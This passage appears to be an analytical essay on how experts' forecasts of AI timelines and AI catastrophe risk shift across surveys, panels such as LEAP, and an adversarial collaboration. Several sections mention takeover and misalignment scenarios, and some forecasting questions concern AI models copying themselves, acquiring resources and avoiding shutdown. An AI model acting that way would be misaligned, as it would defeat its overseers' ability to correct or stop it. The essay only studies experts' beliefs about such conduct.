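Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The surveyors fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the average reached 10 and 50 per cent.

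| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10 per cent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50 per cent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10 per cent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50 per cent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The average date by which respondents gave machines even odds of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in the roughly 14 months between the last two surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The shift over the first six years would have been a very poor guide to how far the average would move in the next one.

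New respondents do not seem to explain the jump. In 2023, researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave almost the same date for every task as those who had not, differing by about three months. Grace and colleagues also compared the two surveys among people who had answered in the same format, leaving out the most extreme answers, and found a shift of 12.5 years (margin of error 7.6 to 17.4). But about five in six of the people they contacted did not reply in either year, and the surveys can't show how many respondents would have given a different answer a year earlier.

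Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 of these tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than those in 2022 for 21 tasks and later dates for 11, and the forecasts moved one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three surveys, 15 had later forecasts than in 2016, even though the forecast for when machines could do every task had become earlier.

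Views about the danger looked steadier. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". But other measures of opinion changed. The mean went from 9 per cent to 14 and back to 9, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 per cent to 38 between 2022 and 2023. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 in 2022. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to about 70 in the later surveys.

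By the start of 2026, AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey and answers to questions about its methods, but its blog listed no newer round.

### How much depends on the wording

In 2016, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every job was 77 years later than the date for doing every task better than people. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The two dates should be similar, because machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job too. From 2016 to 2023, the date for every task moved by only 14 years.

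If both questions describe the same event, or nearly the same one, most of this gap is a framing effect, meaning that people's answers depend on how the question is put. People asked about occupations had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of one job that is very hard to automate may lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

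The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were given fixed years and estimated the probability that machines would be able to do every task by then. The other half were given fixed probabilities and estimated the number of years. In 2023, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. This 17-year gap was larger than the difference between the 2022 and 2023 respondents' forecasts.

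The format effect doesn't undermine the 13-year shift, because AI Impacts used both formats each time, and an effect that stays the same cancels out of the comparison. Even in the format that produced later dates, the 2023 estimate was 34 years, shorter than the 2022 average of 37 years across both formats. But the effect does suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out while answering the survey. Such a person may give a different date a year later without having learned anything, because she thinks of a different job that is hard to automate.

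A similar problem affects the questions about catastrophe. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Each group had only about 150 people, and AI Impacts thinks the difference may be noise, or may come from people finding a specific story easier to believe than a general one.

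### The researchers who answered twice

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) believed their survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, was the first to ask the same people for a second forecast of AI progress. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of those respondents to their earlier forecasts. A member of the team later wrote in a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that these people had received exactly the question they had answered in 2016.

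The first time, the 49 as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2062. The second time, the date was 2076. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance in such a small sample. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply the second time, and in the AI Impacts surveys they tended to expect such machines sooner than others.

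The average combines two groups whose answers changed differently. The 27 people who gave a number of years hardly changed their forecast. Their median for an even chance was 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, which moved the date from 2063 to 2059. The 22 people who gave probabilities became much more doubtful. Their median chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years fell from 22 per cent to 10, even though the 40 years now ended three years later, which should have raised it slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups separately and found a significant change among those who had given probabilities (p = 0.03), but nothing close to one among those who had given years (p = 0.86). Because the change appears with only one of the two ways of asking, it is hard to say that these researchers came to expect human-level machines later.

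The 27 who answered in years also show how much room respondents left for change. In 2016 their median answers were 17 years for a 10 per cent chance, 47 years for an even chance and 97 years for a 90 per cent chance. If these answers were one person's roughly bell-shaped distribution, its standard deviation would be about 31 years. By the rule for forecasts of a date, that person could, without inconsistency, expect her forecast to move by a typical 13 years while she learns enough to reduce her standard deviation to 28. The jump in the 2023 survey fits comfortably within the uncertainty that researchers had been reporting.

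Zhang and colleagues did not publish how much each person's answers changed, but some rows in their supplementary tables on narrower tasks show a single respondent's answers in both years. In 2016 a respondent thought it would be 200 years before a machine had an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2019 the same respondent said five years. On writing a bestselling novel, a respondent went from 50 years to 70.

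Seven more rows each give one person's probability, stated on two occasions, that machines would manage a task within ten years. The probability rose in six rows and fell in one, with changes of 9 to 40 points and an average change of 18. Some of the rise should have happened even if nobody's views had changed, because the ten years ended in 2026 the first time and in 2029 the second. Seven rows, some of which may belong to the same person, can't establish how much researchers' forecasts usually change, but they show individual forecasts changing by amounts that the median of a 49-person group would not reveal.

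One of these respondents may have changed their view less than it seems. In 2016, this researcher gave machines a 20 per cent chance of translating as well as an untrained bilingual person within ten years, 40 per cent within twenty and 80 per cent within fifty. The 2019 survey used shorter periods for these narrower tasks, and the researcher gave 20 per cent within one year, 40 per cent within five and 60 per cent within ten. Translation software did improve a lot in those three years, which could explain the change, but some people may also pick a low, a middling and a high number for whatever three periods they are given.

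The team also surveyed a new sample of authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, and used 296 of their responses. This group gave even odds that by 2060 machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result by their own method, got 2058, and concluded that forecasts had been stable. But the 2016 result was for machines that do *every* task better. People who expect that by 2058 should expect machines to do nine tenths of tasks better considerably earlier. So either researchers had become more pessimistic about progress, or their answers depend little on the definition.

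For the narrower tasks, the direction of change depends on how the forecasts are combined. Zhang and colleagues report that the new sample expected 13 of 18 tasks sooner than the 2016 respondents had, based on the median of the numbers that describe each person's probability curve. Their supplement repeats the comparison using the 2016 study's method, which averages everyone's probabilities for each year. By that method, 7 of the 18 dates moved closer and 11 moved further away. The dates for a bestselling novel and the Putnam moved closer by well over a decade under both methods, but most of the other shifts were so small that their direction depended on the method.

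AI Impacts tried to extend this record in 2022 by inviting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to answer the same questions again. Its summary of the 2022 survey describes the design of this matched panel but gives no results from it, and the later paper by Grace and colleagues gives none either.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the largest set of repeated answers from the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments).

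In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each panellist spread their probability over the levels, and an expected level can be calculated from their answer. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

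The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two rounds for the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

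Of the 264, 74 per cent ended within one level of their first forecast, 15 per cent rose by more than one level and 11 per cent fell by more than one. The institute describes this as an upward revision, which it was on average, but large falls were nearly as common as large rises. Most of this movement is missing from the averages because rises and falls offset each other. Since 11 per cent fell by more than a level and the average still rose by at least 0.20, the average distance moved, counting rises and falls alike, must have been more than 0.42 of a level, over twice the average rise among the experts.

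Some of the 74 per cent who stayed within one level still changed their views. A panellist could move from 7.5 to 8.4 and be counted in this group, though that is a serious change of mind. To raise her expected level by 0.9, she would have to move 45 per cent of her probability from credit cards to agriculture, or make an equally large adjustment.

The panel's forecasts for 2040 moved a lot in only nine months. In the second round, the average expert gave a 35 per cent chance to Level 8, 24 per cent to Level 9 and 11 per cent to Level 10, which leaves 30 per cent for Level 7 and below. The variance of this average forecast is probably a little over 1. Part of that is disagreement between experts, so the typical expert's own variance is smaller. If a consistent forecaster will know the answer by 2040, her variance equals the total squared movement she should expect by then. The panellists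 who moved by more than one level are enough on their own to bring the whole panel's average squared movement above 0.26. The panel therefore made roughly a fifth or more of the expected total squared movement in about a twentieth of the available time.

The panellists may have learned a lot in those nine months. They may also have overreacted to the news, like the geopolitical forecasters whom Augenblick and Rabin studied, or their answers may vary from day to day. Comparing the spread of each panellist's probabilities in the two rounds would help separate these explanations, because people who had learned a lot should have become more certain. The panel may also be unusual, since people who answer questions about AI every month have more reason than most to keep revising their views.

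One forecast in the 2026 round began to look out of date before the survey closed. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

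Neither LEAP nor the 2019 survey asked people in the first round how much they expected their answers to change, so both measure actual change but not expected change. LEAP may soon measure actual change on the question that matters most to alignment researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP's ninth wave, which asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. Repeating that question would show how much individual experts' estimates change.

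### Forecasting what the panel will think

Some of LEAP's questions are about the panel's own future opinions. In the 2026 round, respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panellists will *agree* before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

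The year 2050 applies only if agreement comes before 2100. Someone who gave exactly the experts' median answers would not reach an overall 50 per cent chance until around 2057. An expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to recognise AGI might also expect it to arrive before they agree that it has. For both reasons, and because the definitions differ, comparing 2050 with the 2047 from AI Impacts does not show whether experts have changed their minds.

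The advantage of asking about future opinion is that the institute can score the answers. It can find out whether most of the panel thinks a system counts as AGI by asking them, even though people may argue for years about whether it does.

This method caused a dispute when the first results came out in November 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A reader objected in the comments that the panellists had not given these probabilities. The survey had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like each scenario.

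A share of opinion can be very different from a probability. One panellist might be sure that the state of AI in 2030 will be debatable and that 23 per cent of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 25 per cent chance of progress so obvious that 92 per cent of colleagues will choose it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both should answer 23 per cent. By the same arithmetic that limits how far a credence can grow, someone who gives that answer can assign at most a 46 per cent chance to half the panel or more choosing the rapid scenario. The chance can also be as low as zero, as it is for the first panellist.

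The announcement had also made the rapid scenario sound more definite than it was in the survey. Panellists choose whichever scenario is closest to what has happened, so someone could choose the rapid one in 2030 even if AI had not cured anything.

The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage in its report. The passage now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors a rapid scenario, one that matches *some* of the listed achievements.

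With this correction, the answers are forecasts of opinion that the institute can check in 2030. They come closer to measuring expected change than anything else in these surveys, but they are about a group's opinion. A panel could accurately predict its future average even if its members misjudged how much their own views would change, because an average can hide individual changes, as it did among the Pennsylvania voters.

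## An experiment in which participants predicted their own changes of mind

Two years before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in which people did estimate how much future events would change their own views. In April and May 2023, it paid 11 people who saw a serious risk that AI would destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought this very unlikely to debate the question for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a kind of study in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

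### The tournament that came first

The project grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists who estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Hadshar and the institute, participants went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

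The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months shared with a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. The 2023 study gave fewer people more time and had them spend all of it on AI.

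### The two groups

The institute chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. It wanted the concerned group to be people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent, although two of the 11 turned out to put it lower. To find them, it began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

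The concerned group is closer to alignment researchers than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys are, but not all of its members worked on alignment. The institute also wanted people who could present the concerned view clearly, and such people may have had more settled opinions than their colleagues.

Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

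The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this might be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. In a final survey, both groups could state the other side's main arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

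### What changed in eight weeks

The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them the same and none raised them.

Many participants did not credit the other side's arguments for their changes of mind. Of the six who became less worried, three pointed to how governments and the public were responding to AI. (OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March.) One had looked again at how often other human species died out after meeting ours, and one now thought it more likely that an AI would take over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

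Individual sceptics' estimates moved a good deal, which their median does not show. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had made a typing error. One went from 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, and another from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent.

Some participants changed their estimates simply because they had thought about the question for longer. One concerned participant had at first left regulation out of the estimate. A sceptic raised their estimate after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, then lowered it part of the way after working out that such a collapse in the world economy would mean that at least 85 per cent of the population had died. A person could list every future event that might change her mind and still not foresee changes like these, because they come from noticing what she has overlooked.

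Another sceptic started at 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million. During a call, this participant put the chance that events in the next seven years would change that number at maybe 50 per cent, and said the change would almost certainly be upwards. The participant then realised that the original estimate was probably already too low, as the averaging rule implies.

The participant multiplied the estimate by ten, which is the right correction for someone who sees an even chance of it growing about twentyfold. Later the same person multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Under the 1/x limit, a hundredfold rise should have had at most a 1 per cent chance, and this one took about two months. The case suggests that asking people how much they expect to change can expose a badly chosen number, though it is a single, extreme case.

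Readers disagreed about whether the concerned group should have changed its views more. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, argued that a long, complicated argument is probably a poor one if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. Another thought that the concerned side needs long arguments because it is predicting a break with historical precedent.

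### How the study scored a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all to be settled by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, 33 meant to take about ten minutes each and four about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that an event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. These two numbers and the participant's current probability of a catastrophe imply the probability of one if the event does *not* happen.

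Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which they define as how much learning the answer would change a person's belief, in expectation. A question scores highly if the person is unsure of the answer and the answer could change their belief a lot.

Their example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will put the risk at 28 per cent. For her credences to average 20 per cent, she must put the risk at 15.7 per cent if it doesn't happen.

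The score for moving from an old credence p to a new credence q is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), using base-10 logarithms. It gives more weight to a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent than to many larger changes in the middle of the scale. Alice's score is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighted by the 35 and 65 per cent chances she gives these outcomes, the scores average 0.0045.

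To interpret that number, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the maximum score, which a question would get if its answer told Alice for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, the maximum is 0.217, so Alice's question scores about 2 per cent of that.

A question that scores 2 per cent can still move a person a fair distance. Alice expects this one to move her up by 8 points or down by 4.3, which is 5.6 points on average. The score is low because it is relative to the crystal ball, which would move her by 20 points or by 80. Under the movement formula, which uses squared changes, the question also accounts for about 2 per cent of her uncertainty.

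### Whether the participants expected stable views

Each participant had one question that scored highest for them. In the concerned group, the median of these top scores was 5.3 per cent of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a score of this size with a participant whose forecast starts at 25 per cent and who gives some event a 20 per cent chance. The forecast would fall to about 6 per cent if the event happened and rise to about 30 per cent if it didn't. This participant should expect their forecast to move about 7.5 points on average when they learn whether the event happened.

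She will learn much else by 2030, so to be consistent, she should expect her views to move at least that far in total. The true figure may be lower, because choosing the highest of 37 hasty answers tends to select errors as well as real cruxes. Still, people who gave such answers hardly seem to expect their views to stay the same.

The study's headline figure seems to show the opposite, but it comes from a different score, the "value of discrimination", which measures how far two people expect to converge. On that score, one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. This crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

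The figure comes from two participants, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and expected that estimate to barely change whatever METR concluded. Yael put the risk at 22.9 per cent, and expected to raise it to 30.5 per cent if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4 per cent if it didn't. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 percentage points or shrink to about 19.

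Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the two outcomes by giving the finding a 22 per cent chance, a compromise between Blake's estimate of 15 per cent and Yael's of 31.5. On their logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement shrinks by 5.35 per cent, which they convert into a reduction of 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps under the two outcomes directly gives a reduction of about one point.

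By Yael's own numbers, the answer should move Yael's estimate by nearly five points on average, but Yael should not expect it to bring the two closer together, because Yael's later credences must average 22.9. The calculated gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. Two consistent people can both expect to change their minds a lot and still expect to remain as far apart as they are now, as long as their views will not cross. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point in its summary that if a single question could bring two people much closer together, they would probably disagree less already.

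The small figure therefore fits the view that no single question could provide much information about the disagreement, and it is not evidence that the concerned group expected their views to stay stable. The sceptics' answers are harder to explain this way. For the median sceptic, more than a dozen of the 37 questions had no value. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1 to 1 per cent if METR found those abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 per cent chance. A consistent person could have given it up to 10 per cent. The sceptics' low credences limited how much change they could consistently expect, but on this question they expected much less than that limit.

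These expected changes are hard to compare with what happened during the project. In eight weeks, the concerned participants moved by an average of five points, two thirds of the change their typical best question implied for the whole period to 2030. But one person, who went from 60 per cent to 30, accounts for more than half of that average, and the median change was only 1.6 points. The weeks after GPT-4 were also unusually eventful.

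### Waiting for one's peers to change their minds

Each group's top crux among the questions to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their probability of an AI catastrophe had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20 per cent chance and would lower their own probability of a catastrophe to 6 per cent if it happened.

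This question is the closest the study came to forecasting how much alignment researchers will change their minds. If the five researchers changed their views independently, a 20 per cent chance that three or more would halve their estimates corresponds to about a one in three chance for each of them. That figure is rough because they will see much of the same evidence. The question also leaves out anyone who becomes more worried. Even so, the participants plainly thought large changes among leading researchers were possible.

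The sceptics' top question was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. The median sceptic gave this a 5 per cent chance and would raise their own estimate of the risk of extinction to 1 per cent if it happened. Each group gave much less weight to the views of the other group's experts. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said that a change in those researchers' views would not affect their own estimate.

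Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence than to simply follow their peers. If so, these questions may have scored well because they let people expect a change without having to imagine its cause. Someone who can't think of an argument that would halve her estimate may readily accept that three sensible colleagues could come across one.

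### How far to trust the predicted changes

A person's stated probability conditional on an event predicts her later view only if she reacts to the event as she now thinks she should. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that some participants did not react this way. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would not have changed their estimate if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. If the government adopted four of a list of 12 proposed AI policies, the median estimate would have been 20 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if it didn't. Yet three people in the same group lowered their estimates during the project because of political and public attention to AI, including the one who went from 60 per cent to 30.

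This is the study's only direct evidence that people underestimated how much their views would change, and it is weak. It comes from three people, who were reacting mostly to a change in public attitudes that none of the policy questions described. When the group spent an hour on a similar question about US policy, the median answers were 18 per cent if the government acted and 28 per cent if it didn't, so participants did expect policy to matter after thinking about it at length.

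The extra time made an even bigger difference to a question about AI causing two disasters, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected to go up to 37 per cent if this happened. After an hour, the median was 17 per cent, below the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Participants could reasonably disagree, because such disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. Still, if another 50 minutes of thought can reverse the direction of a predicted change, the prediction is a weak guide to what the person will think in 2030.

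The wording of the METR question added to the uncertainty. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post about the study found several of the question's definitions confusing, and thought one of its conditions would be much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware.

### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes have a deadline of 2030, and each answer is a chance to check the predicted changes of mind. One crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. A solution counts only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that its key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

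The sceptics had thought such a proof more likely than the concerned group had, with a median of 20 per cent against 10 per cent. Neither group expected it to change their views much. The median concerned participant expected to be at 20 per cent after a proof and 24 per cent without one, while the median sceptic expected to be at 0.12 per cent after a proof and 0.10 per cent without one.

Those answers are worth testing, because people may react more strongly to such a proof than they predicted in a ten-minute forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set lists every participant's conditional forecasts under a pseudonym, so the institute can compare them with what the same people think later. It would have to separate the effect of each event from the effects of everything else that has happened in AI since 2023. That may be impossible for a single question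 but should be easier across all 37.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it wanted to know whether people who are accurate about the near future also have distinctive views about long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

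The two groups were equally accurate overall, but both expected slower AI progress in mathematics than occurred. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so the overall result is a poor guide to which group to trust on AI. The short-term record therefore gave little help to sceptics and concerned participants who had hoped it would show which side should change its mind.

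## What AI safety researchers ranked as the main danger, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, four surveys polled people who work on AI safety, and one researcher interviewed 17 of them at length. These sources show what the field worried about at each date, but it is harder to tell from them whether anyone changed their mind, because each survey asked different people different questions.

### Five scenarios in August 2020

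In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety or governance at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential AI safety group. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 (56 per cent) replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports how these researchers thought AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

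Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was. Three scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong aims. In "Superintelligence", named after Nick Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. In another, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

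No single danger ranked clearly above the rest. The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". But individual respondents disagreed strongly. Nearly two thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios, yet every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent.

Respondents still saw misaligned AI as the largest part of the danger, with the median respondent putting a total of 50 per cent on the three scenarios about it. War and misuse each averaged between 15 and 18 per cent, so respondents already attributed about a third of the danger to things people would do deliberately with AI.

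Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents how their views had changed, which none of the later surveys seems to have done. Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This figure relies on memory, which was unreliable in the studies of political opinion, and it doesn't show how much anyone had lowered their estimate.

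The figure also concerns a scenario's share of the danger, which can fall even if the scenario seems as likely as ever. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Suppose a researcher gave "Superintelligence" a 10 per cent chance and every other AI catastrophe 2 per cent in total, so that "Superintelligence" made up 83 per cent of the danger. If she later reads about war and misuse and raises the 2 per cent to 10, its share falls to 50 per cent, although she is just as worried about it as before. Many of the 69 per cent may likewise have changed their minds only about the other dangers.

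### A higher estimate nine months later

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them (38 per cent) replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports their answers. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20 per cent, and the mean about 30, for this happening because of too little technical safety research. The median was 30 per cent, and the mean about 40, for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

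Clarke and colleagues had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. One of them reported a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 23 per cent in the comments on Bensinger's survey. Their question covered war, misuse and failure to make good use of AI, while Bensinger's second question covered only systems that don't do what their deployers want. Bensinger's narrower question should have produced a lower number, but its median was three times as high.

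Neither organiser thought researchers had become three times as worried in nine months. They pointed to chance, differences in wording, and the fact that Bensinger worked at MIRI and had just argued on a public forum that the risk was high. In his survey, 5 of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. The MIRI staff's median answer to his second question was 70 per cent.

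MIRI respondents can't explain the whole difference, because the median among respondents who named another employer was still 26 per cent. Bensinger noted that his survey had gone to people at OpenAI and DeepMind, which the 2020 survey had left out, and that the 2020 survey had gone to more small groups and more organisations with other main interests. He also thought the answer format mattered. His respondents could write any number, while those in 2020 chose from a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal.

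Some researchers may really have become more worried as well, but the two surveys can't separate that from everything else that differed between them.

### Research directions and past mistakes, 2023 to 2024

AE Studio (2024), a company that does some alignment research, reported a survey of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on two discussion forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The survey was an open call, so it has no response rate. Only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more, so most had not yet joined it at the time of the earlier surveys.

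AE Studio asked respondents how promising they found different kinds of technical research. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside them. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work. Most respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and more than 60 per cent supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. We can infer little about their threat models from these answers, since someone might favour evaluations because she fears a deceptive AI or terrorists with a helpful one.

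McLean (2024) asked about the dangers directly in 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, held from March 2023 to February 2024. Takeover by a misaligned AI was still the most common account of how a catastrophe would happen. Seven interviewees accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, said language models were turning out to be good at understanding what people mean, and that if an AI took over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent and the chance of AI making extreme inequality permanent at about 5 per cent.

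McLean also asked what mistakes the field had made. Nine people said it had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, and eight said it was too insular. Six criticised how it communicated with the public. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped create all three. Four said too many people deferred to a few leading thinkers, and three said the field had neglected the public and government policy. These are minimum counts, because not every subject came up in every interview. Several of the criticisms were aimed at MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part, although McLean had invited some of its staff.

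The list shows what experienced people thought had gone wrong by 2024, but it is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. Someone who had disliked abstract arguments since 2015 would have given the same answer. The interviewers also asked about the community's mistakes, not the interviewees' own.

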